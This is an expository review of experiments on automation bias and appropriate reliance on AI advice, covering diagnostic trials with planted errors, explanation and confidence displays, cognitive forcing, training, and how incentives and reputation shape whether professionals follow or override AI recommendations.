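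The course on AI evidently did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. It may have helped them, but the trial can't show this because all the doctors had taken the course. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted doctors, but the comparison was with doctors who received error-free advice. The trial had no doctors working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the help that correct advice gave the comparison group rather than from harm done by the errors.

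Wrong advice can also make health professionals less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors received the errors, and those who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, so doctors without the warnings must have missed errors they could have caught. Because nobody received error-free advice, the trial can't show whether the errors did more or less damage than errors in GPT-4o's advice had.

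### Differences by experience

Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

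| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

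Each group had only about nine radiologists on average, and the experiment is too old to show how people respond to an AI that argues for its rating. It also had no condition without suggestions, so it can't rule out that the inexperienced radiologists would have found the 12 mammograms harder than their colleagues did even without bad advice.

### Trials in which AI raised accuracy

When nobody plants errors, doctors often do better with AI. In an earlier trial by the team in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors with AI training diagnosed cases with or without ordinary access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. In the team's later trial, also in Pakistan, doctors with similar training did considerably worse when the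 chatbot's advice contained planted errors.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a more recent model, with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. They worked on difficult written cases and could name up to three possible diagnoses for each. Participants without AI included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases. Participants who first gave their own answer, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise it, included the correct diagnosis in 57.5%.

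In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's advice was right. The doctors corrected their answers in 85 of these cases, a relative AI reliance of 48%, and kept a wrong answer in the other 93, so under-reliance was common. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

That last figure, one in 69, seems to understate how often doctors gave in to wrong advice. The 69 answers make up about a quarter of all those in the AI group, which matches the group's accuracy before it saw any advice. They therefore seem to include every answer that was right at first, even where GPT-5 was also right and couldn't have misled anyone. With only one known case, though, the true rate was probably still low.

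The size of the gain is also uncertain. Before they saw the suggestions, doctors in the AI group scored 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group may have made less effort because they knew they would see suggestions, or the groups may have differed by chance. The gain of about 20 points between groups is a more reliable estimate than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Even that comparison favored the AI, because the doctors without AI had no reference material to use instead.

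Doctors with conventional reference material are harder to improve on. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a chatbot added only two points to the scores of doctors using such material, a difference that chance could explain. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with this system when they answered first, and 85% when the AI answered first. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

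Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these trials. GPT-5 scored 77.1% by itself on the kidney cases, almost 20 points more than the doctors it advised. However, written cases favour the AI because someone has already gathered the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to work out what to ask.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to this situation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that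 makes the assistant, but the people who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors' first diagnoses matched the suggestion if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Doctors would have made many of these errors anyway. The 17-point difference suggests some over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

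### From planted errors to net benefit

A planted-error trial measures how vulnerable doctors are when advice is wrong. Whether they are better off with the AI depends also on how much they gain when it is right, and on how often it is wrong:

Net effect = (1 − error rate) × gain from right advice − error rate × loss from wrong advice

This can be rearranged as:

Net effect = gain from right advice − error rate × (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

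The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice are both relative to a doctor working alone. The trial with GPT-4o compared right and wrong advice on the same cases, so it could estimate the sum of the gain and the loss, about 28 points, but not the size of each. The table gives the net effect in points for three assumed values of the gain.

| AI's error rate | Gain of 5 (loss of 23) | Gain of 10 (loss of 18) | Gain of 20 (loss of 8) |
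|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3.6 | +8.6 | +18.6 |
| 10% | +2.2 | +7.2 | +17.2 |
| 20% | −0.6 | +4.4 | +14.4 |
| 50%, as in the trial | −9.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 |

With a gain of 10 points, the AI does more good than harm as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases. With a gain of 5 points, the limit is 18%. A hospital therefore can't tell from the trial result alone whether it should use the AI.

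The calculation assumes that doctors respond to each error in the same way however rare errors are. They may check less if the AI has been right for months, and each error would then do more harm. On the other hand, the trial may exaggerate the loss, because planted errors can mislead doctors on easy cases, whereas doctors would have made some of an AI's ordinary mistakes without it, as in the Spanish consultations. The formula also does not account for how serious each error is.

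A hospital would need to apply the calculation to different kinds of patient as well as to its average patient. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases overall but in 40% of those involving a rare disease. If right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 18, doctors would be 8.6 points more accurate overall but 1.2 points less accurate for patients with the rare disease.

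## Experiments on how advice is presented

If staff can't reliably tell good AI advice from bad, their employer could change how the system presents it. The system could explain its advice, display a confidence level, or wait until the professional has recorded their own view. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in a single session with online volunteers. Most had a clearer effect on how often people followed the AI than on how well they judged when to follow it.

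The hundred loan files from earlier show why this matters. The selective adviser follows the AI in 90% of the 22 files where only the AI is right, and in 40% of the 12 files where only she is right. The effect of any remedy on her score is:

Change in right decisions = 22 × change in the share of right advice she follows − 12 × change in the share of wrong advice she follows

Suppose a warning makes her more suspicious and lowers her acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 20 percentage points. She would lose 4.4 right decisions and gain 2.4, a net loss of two. A remedy that lowered her acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and of right advice by only 5 would give her a net gain of 1.3. But if the bank bought a better AI, so that only the AI was right in 30 files and only she was right in 4, even this remedy would lead to a net loss of 0.7. A remedy that works in a laboratory where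 half of the advice is wrong could therefore lead to worse decisions in a bank where very little of the advice is wrong.

### Explanations before chatbots

An explanation could help an adviser notice when the AI's advice rests on a bad reason. For example, if the AI rates a firm as risky because its sales halved, an adviser who knows that the firm sold a division last year can discount the rating.

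Early experiments gave mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues reported a benefit from explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Participants who saw explanations with the AI's recommendations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. However, the group without explanations had only 19 people, and an overall score can't show whether those who saw explanations accepted more right advice or rejected more wrong advice.

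Bansal and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations in a 2021 experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A small pilot, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that the type of explanation could matter. Participants followed 62% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which facts had influenced the AI, and 71% when the AI justified its recommendation with a predicted outcome. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

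Vasconcelos, who has studied why AI explanations often fail, suggests that the reason is the effort of using them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, she discusses an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text by reading the text or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so she wasn't surprised that people just accepted the answer. She argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

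By this account, a bank should judge an explanation by how quickly its adviser can check it. She can check "Sales fell by a third in March" in a minute if the relevant page of the accounts is attached. Checking "The management team appears inexperienced" might take her an afternoon, and she would learn little from rereading it.

### Written reasons in proposal screening

Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested how such reasons affect people screening real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. Its staff reject about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. The researchers asked GPT-4 to recommend passing or rejecting each of 48 applications to a 2024 health competition. They then had 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates,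 and 156 students, screen a selection of them. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, and its recommendation with written reasons.

| Condition | Agreed with GPT-4 overall | Agreed when it recommended rejection | Agreed when it recommended passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 38% | 78% |
| Recommendation alone | 73% | about 60% | 88% |
| Recommendation with reasons | 75% | about 65% | 88% |

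The screeners without AI never saw GPT-4's recommendations, so their 54% agreement with them is the baseline. Showing screeners the recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and adding written reasons raised it by only two more.

When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, such as the quality of the application, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they saw its reasons. When it recommended rejection on factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype, the reasons made no significant difference. This fits Vasconcelos's account, because a screener could look for a prototype in the application but had no quick way to check a judgement of quality.

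More agreement did not mean better decisions. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it, but that giving reasons for the recommendations brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who saw reasons rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The results leave some doubt about whether explained advice was better than none, but it was no better than unexplained advice in either version.

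Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced evaluators, although most of them were students. Lane and colleagues did find similar effects among experts and non-experts.

Some of the AI's influence came from a threshold the researchers chose. They wanted GPT-4 to reject more than half of the applications, so they passed only those it scored at 75% or higher on every criterion, a cutoff they describe as somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48, and screeners with AI became nine percentage points more likely to reject an application. A bank that set its AI to be cautious could similarly make its advisers more cautious without instructing them to be.

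Screeners who saw GPT-4's reasons took no longer than those who didn't, but everyone had a limit of two and a half minutes per application. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria, which would take roughly four minutes to read in full. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of reasons that people have time to check. Screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen its reasons. They may have found mistakes, or looked further because they already disagreed.

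More persuasive writing doesn't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people who saw a language model's explanations were about as accurate as people who saw only its prediction, however persuasive the explanations were. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

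### Loan officers who chose not to know

Explanations of AI advice can help only if professionals read them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Before deciding, they could choose whether to see the reasons for the AI's prediction (details from Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*).

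When the AI's reasons showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override it. But those whose bonus depended on repayment tended to ask for the AI's prediction and avoid its reasons. They could then fund the more profitable loan without finding out whether the AI had discriminated.

Saving effort can't fully explain why participants avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, although they still took time to read. Many participants seem to have avoided the explanations because reading them might reveal something uncomfortable.

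Some of these overrides would count as under-reliance if repayment were the only goal, but a lender that also wants to treat borrowers fairly might want its staff to make them. An employer should therefore decide what its explanations are for before measuring their effect on overrides.

In a secondary experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. The explanations were useful when combined with something participants already knew, but participants didn't think this through in advance. Suppose a loan adviser knows that a firm has just replaced a broken machine. This changes her decision if the AI's reason for a poor rating is last year's fall in output, but not if the reason is the firm's debt. She has to imagine what she would do in each case to see that the explanation is worth opening. A bank could spare her this step by showing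 the main reason next to the rating, but she would then see uncomfortable reasons too, and might still ignore them.

### Evidence beside the answer

An AI system can show its evidence as well as describe it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online participants assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill could ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

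Some participants also saw written reasons for the verdict. Others saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted. A comparison group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
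| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups rejected most of the wrong verdicts, and the explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the documents, which participants said they used more than any other source. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the documents.

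Participants opened less of the evidence when the AI gave explanations, apparently because they treated the explanations as a summary. This saves time when the summary is accurate. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, so those most inclined to accept a wrong verdict were also less likely to use the evidence against it.

Where the evidence appears probably affects whether people look at it. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, the documents were part of the screen, and all but three participants opened at least one. A bank could try this by placing the relevant page of the accounts next to the rating.

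Choosing to do more research is also milder than overriding the AI, because participants who declined a correct verdict delayed a decision without making a wrong one. If a bank's staff responded the same way, they would have to do more research on about a quarter of the AI's correct ratings.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure should help an adviser focus her checks on the ratings most likely to be wrong. This works only if the AI reports lower confidence when it is wrong and she responds to the difference.

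Warren and colleagues' participants did respond to the AI's stated certainty, using 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, so the figure couldn't help anyone tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If the AI had been right more often when it was more certain, the same response would have been useful.

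The percentages were also hard to interpret. The AI judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty". The researchers had calculated certainty from how widely the model spread its probability across possible answers, but the figure could be misread as the probability that the claim was false, in which case the AI should have called it true. An employer that displays such a figure should check that staff will interpret it correctly.

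Even a well-calibrated probability may not be enough to improve a professional's decisions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, middling probabilities made some readings worse. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, where the AI's advice contained planted errors, accuracy warnings helped doctors, but the same warnings could make doctors reject too much correct advice when errors are rare.

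### Advice split by type of input

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, and an adviser might want to know whether the assessments based on each kind agree. A bank's AI could, for example, give one rating based on the accounts and another based on payment records. Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of showing separate assessments on 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. The AI combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Independently of this, half of the participants received written explanations.

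The researchers chose cars for which the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. When they could see that the assessments disagreed, they behaved much as they did without that information.

Participants had some reason to be reassured by agreement, because in many real systems two sources that agree are more likely to be right, and nobody had told them that this system was different. Their failure to respond to disagreement is more worrying, because an adviser most needs to look again when her sources conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they disagree, and explaining what the disagreement means for the reliability of the advice.

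The explanations made people more accurate, whether or not they saw the separate assessments. But Mishra and colleagues found that explanations also made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often could raise people's accuracy without improving their judgement. If the AI had usually been wrong in disputed cases, the same explanations would probably have lowered accuracy.

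People may find some kinds of conflicting information easier to use than others. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular. In another they cite, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. A contradiction between an AI's reasons and its conclusion may be direct evidence of a mistake, whereas a conflicting second opinion doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

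### Evidence without a verdict

An AI could also leave out the recommendation. Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should present evidence for and against each possible answer and let the person decide, an approach he called evaluative AI. An adviser would see that a firm's sales and debts were both rising, but would not be given a rating to accept or reject. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which applies the idea to a clinic, recommends it for rare, high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable.

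Withholding the AI's recommendation prevents an adviser from copying it, but also deprives her of advice that may be more accurate than her own judgement. She has to read and weigh the evidence in every case, so she saves little time.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a behavioural experiment in which evaluative AI did not significantly improve people's decisions. Participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think in much the same way as people using ordinary AI advice. Warren and colleagues' participants read far more, but they had documents rather than an AI's list of arguments, and the researchers had asked them to judge whether the AI was reliable.

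Selective evidence can also point towards an answer. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent often adopted its preferred method after hearing only the best case for it. An evaluative system would have to present both sides fairly, and an adviser would struggle to notice if it didn't.

### A signal that a moment matters

*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, tested two kinds of AI advice with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it signaled only that the moment was critical. The players also played games without help.

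Showing players the best move and only signalling that a move mattered both led to better results than no help. Players who saw the best move made better moves at those moments, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Players who received only the signal slowed down and thought harder, which improved the immediate move by less but also led to stronger play afterwards. For expert players, the signal provided more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move. Novices gained less from it, presumably because knowing that a move matters helps little if they can't find a good one.

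Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes partly to reduced effort. One player quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Players may also have struggled because the recommended move led to a position they didn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong chess program chooses its best move on the assumption that the player will continue perfectly. Suppose that with perfect play afterwards, move A would win 70% of games and move B 60%, but that if a particular player continued, A would win 45% and B 52%. A program that ignored her ability would recommend A, although B gives her the better chance. Narayanan and colleagues propose taking the player's likely next moves into account.

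The same could happen with a loan. An AI might recommend a complex repayment plan that works only if the adviser monitors it closely for three years. If she doesn't understand the plan well enough to monitor it, a simpler one could be better for both the bank and the client. A one-off decision to approve or refuse a loan is less like a chess game, because no further moves depend on it.

A signal without a recommendation can't persuade an adviser to accept a wrong answer, but she may come to rely on the signal. In Skitka's flight task, when the aid failed to announce events, students using it missed far more of them than unaided students did. The chess program rarely made mistakes, so the players weren't tested in the same way. A bank that flagged its difficult files would need to check how carefully its advisers read the unflagged ones.

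### The adviser's own answer first

Cognitive forcing makes a person think before accepting advice. The simplest method is to have her record her own answer before she sees the AI's, so that she has to examine the case herself and can see any disagreement. Mishra and colleagues conclude from earlier work that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

Asking professionals to answer before they see the AI's advice may also increase under-reliance, because they may defend an answer they have already written down. The kidney specialists in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial answered first, and they kept about half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. No group in that trial saw GPT-5's suggestions without answering first, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

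Everett and colleagues compared having doctors answer before the AI with having them answer after it, and found no visible benefit from answering first. But their system also compared its diagnosis with the doctor's, which may have mattered more than the order. Some of the analysts who stated a preference kept it when Anthropic's agent argued against it. Stating the preference may not be why they kept it, because people with firm views are probably more likely both to state them and to keep them.

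Answering first also gives up most of the time that AI could save. Suppose an adviser takes 40 minutes to review a loan file without the AI and 25 minutes with it. If she has to reach her own conclusion on every file before seeing the AI's rating, the bank loses the 15 minutes saved per file, or 25 hours per hundred files.

The bank could instead ask advisers for a first answer, before they see the AI's advice, on a random tenth of files. This would take two and a half hours per hundred files and give the bank a record of its advisers' initial judgments, which most employers lack. Once the outcomes were known, the bank could calculate how often advisers followed right and wrong advice. The figures would cover only the files on which advisers answered first, and advisers might behave differently on the rest.

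Other forms of cognitive forcing make people wait for the advice or ask for it. These measures may not be enough. Having to ask for the AI's answer made little difference in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with film questions, and an adviser who has to wait 30 seconds may not use the time to think.

Forcing people to think also goes against a strong preference for avoiding mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this preference across many kinds of task. If a bank requires advisers to enter their own answer on every file before they see the rating, some may type in a rough guess to get to it.

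In a more demanding version, the adviser gives her view on each part of a case, then discusses with the AI the points where they differ. Mishra and colleagues report that this improved appropriate reliance compared with conventional explanations in an earlier experiment. It is one of the few remedies with evidence of better selection of which advice to follow, perhaps because the adviser focuses on specific disagreements. But she must form several opinions per case, which would be hard to justify for routine loans.

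### Training with feedback on errors

Training could directly improve an adviser's selection of which AI ratings to accept by teaching her where the AI tends to fail. If she learned that its ratings were poor for firms with only one year of accounts, she could check those more carefully and accept the others sooner. Once trained, she might even save time.

General instruction about AI is a different matter. It did not protect the consultants with GPT-4 or the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice.

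Feedback on individual decisions looks more promising, but the evidence is indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they received feedback and money together, while Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers remained overconfident despite feedback on every statement. Neither experiment isolated the effect of showing people the AI's mistakes.

An adviser can't easily learn the same lesson from her ordinary work. Suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of established firms and 15% of new ones. If she reviews 20 files of each kind, she should expect one mistake among the established firms and three among the new ones, but there is an 18% chance that she would see no more than one among the new firms. She would also have to wait years for the outcomes.

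A bank could speed this up with old loans whose outcomes it already knows. Advisers could judge a few hundred files with the AI's ratings and learn the result after each one, with the files grouped to make the AI's weak spots easy to see. The proportion of wrong ratings should be close to what advisers will see at work, or the training might make them too suspicious. The bank would have to repeat the training when it changed the AI, because a new system could fail on different firms.

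### From single sessions to weeks of work

None of the randomised experiments on these remedies followed professionals for weeks. The MIT Solve staff and reviewers screened proposals in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial worked on written cases. The participants in the loan, fact-checking and used-car experiments were not working professionals in those fields. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* follows a system in a clinic over a longer period, but it is a case study, so it can't establish how much the design changed doctors' decisions.

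The effects could change considerably with repetition. A warning that at first makes a doctor look twice may go unnoticed after a few weeks, especially if most of the advice she checks turns out to be right. Similarly, Parasuraman and Riley observed that operators learned to ignore alarms when too many were false. Evidence placed beside a rating might become more useful as an adviser learns which page to check, or she might stop opening the evidence.

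A bank with several branches could test whether the effect of one of these designs lasts by introducing it at a few randomly chosen branches and comparing them with the others for some months. A design that halved the acceptance of wrong ratings in its first week would be of little use if advisers had learned to click past it by the tenth. The bank would need to include some files with known outcomes, and to count how often advisers rejected right advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice.

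## Experiments on incentives, accountability and reputation

An adviser may have reasons to override the AI even when she can see that it is probably right, or to follow it even when she can see that it is probably wrong. Her bonus may depend on how many files she closes. Her manager may blame her for a default only if the AI had warned against the loan, and her colleagues may think less of her for always agreeing with a machine. Clearer explanations and confidence figures would not remove these reasons.

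Advice is sometimes awkward to act on. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* describes hotel pricing, where changing a price takes staff some effort, so their interests conflict with the algorithm's objective. In an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys, 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm's score. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that managers departed from the algorithm's rating to protect working relationships, which they could do without doubting that the rating was right.

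### Managers who paid less for overrides

De Véricourt, Kremer and Nikpayam tested whether managers punish people for overriding AI recommendations. In their laboratory experiment, a decision-maker received an AI recommendation and either followed it or chose differently. A manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some could see only one, and some could see none.

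According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers in a laboratory experiment paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's recommendation, even when their own knowledge had led them to a better decision. Decision-makers responded by relying too much on the AI and ignoring what they knew, which made their decisions worse. The release gives no figures for the penalty, the change in reliance or the number of participants. It also claims that the results show over-reliance "in many organisations", and Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025) makes a similar claim. A laboratory experiment can show that managers will punish good overrides, but it can't show how many firms do so.

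Managers may have reason to pay less for a successful override. They can't see everything the decision-maker knew, so they may attribute the result to luck. If most overrides turn out worse than the AI's advice, managers may want to discourage all overrides. But paying less also teaches people with useful information to withhold it.

Albright found a related effect among judges deciding on bail. The algorithm's predictions stayed the same, but the use of recommendations based on them changed. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to mistakes having milder consequences for judges who followed the recommendation, much as McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their theory of asymmetric blame. Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

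### Workers who relied less when an evaluator could see it

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) found pressure in the opposite direction. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour platform, to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", then saw an AI's answer. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

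The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to do it again for $20. A human resources (HR) specialist would score the workers to help decide who got the offers. For a third of them, the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had been instructed to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same AI. Workers therefore had no official reason to hide their reliance on the AI.

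| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the falls in reliance and final accuracy are unlikely to be. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, without getting more of them right. They also became no better at choosing when to switch. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden, to bring their reliance down to the same level. This reduced the AI's benefit to them from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

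Even when nobody could see their reliance on the AI, workers scored about six points less than the AI would have scored alone. Workers whose reliance was visible scored another 2.7 points lower, so visibility accounted for roughly a third of their total gap.

### What the workers were afraid of

After the task, workers chose whether public feedback on their profiles would praise their hard work, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the hidden group, whose feedback would not show how much they had relied on the AI, 11.9% chose confidence. Almog told the other group that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average, and 25.8% of them chose confidence. Hard work was the most popular choice in both groups.

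Almog also reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may have prompted some of the concern the exercise was meant to measure. This doesn't affect the main result, because the workers finished the task before they heard about the feedback. In a later questionnaire, 283 of the workers rated confidence in their judgement as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important when working with AI.

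The workers' fear of a penalty was realistic, at least if the evaluators were people like themselves. Ninety-three returning workers each scored 20 profiles showing other workers' accuracy and reliance. A higher score made the evaluator more likely to be matched with that worker later, and evaluators would earn more if their match was accurate. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. Switching to the AI's answer three more times therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

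This penalty may not reflect prejudice. Chance typically moves a score on 50 images by about six percentage points, so an evaluator might treat low reliance as further evidence of skill. But the AI was more accurate than any worker was unaided, and workers who switched to its answers less often generally hurt their own results.

Almog tried to reduce the fear by telling half of the visible group that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. This made no difference. Some workers said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. In an earlier version of the paper, Almog (2025) describes a companion experiment in which what others thought of people had no effect on their pay. People still relied on the AI less when they worried about their image, which reduced their chances of a bonus.

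The freelancers did short jobs for a stranger. Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary workplaces, where employers judge people on vaguer criteria. That is plausible, but a manager with years of evidence about an adviser's work has less need to judge her by how often she agrees with the AI. Professionals may well share the freelancers' fear. Almog cites a study in which doctors who read about colleagues relying on generative AI thought those colleagues had weaker clinical skills.

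### Why the penalties differ

Almog includes a simple model of the decision to switch, which can be extended to cover penalties for overriding. The adviser gets one unit of credit for a right decision, and both penalties are fractions of that unit. She will follow the AI if her confidence in her own answer is below:

AI's chance of being right − penalty for relying + penalty for overriding

Suppose a bank employee disagrees with the AI about a file, and the AI has an 85% chance of being right. With no penalties, she will follow it unless she is more than 85% sure of her own answer. If her evaluator penalises reliance as heavily as Almog's returning workers did, the threshold falls to 49%, so she will keep an answer she thinks is only 60% likely to be right. With a penalty of 0.10 for overriding and none for relying, the threshold rises to 95%, and she will give up an answer she is 90% sure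 of. Equal penalties for relying and overriding would cancel out, but a bank has no reason to expect them to be equal.

The workers in Almog's experiment committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so accepting the AI's answer meant visibly changing their minds. But in the managers' experiment, the decision-makers started with the AI's recommendation, so rejecting it was the conspicuous act.

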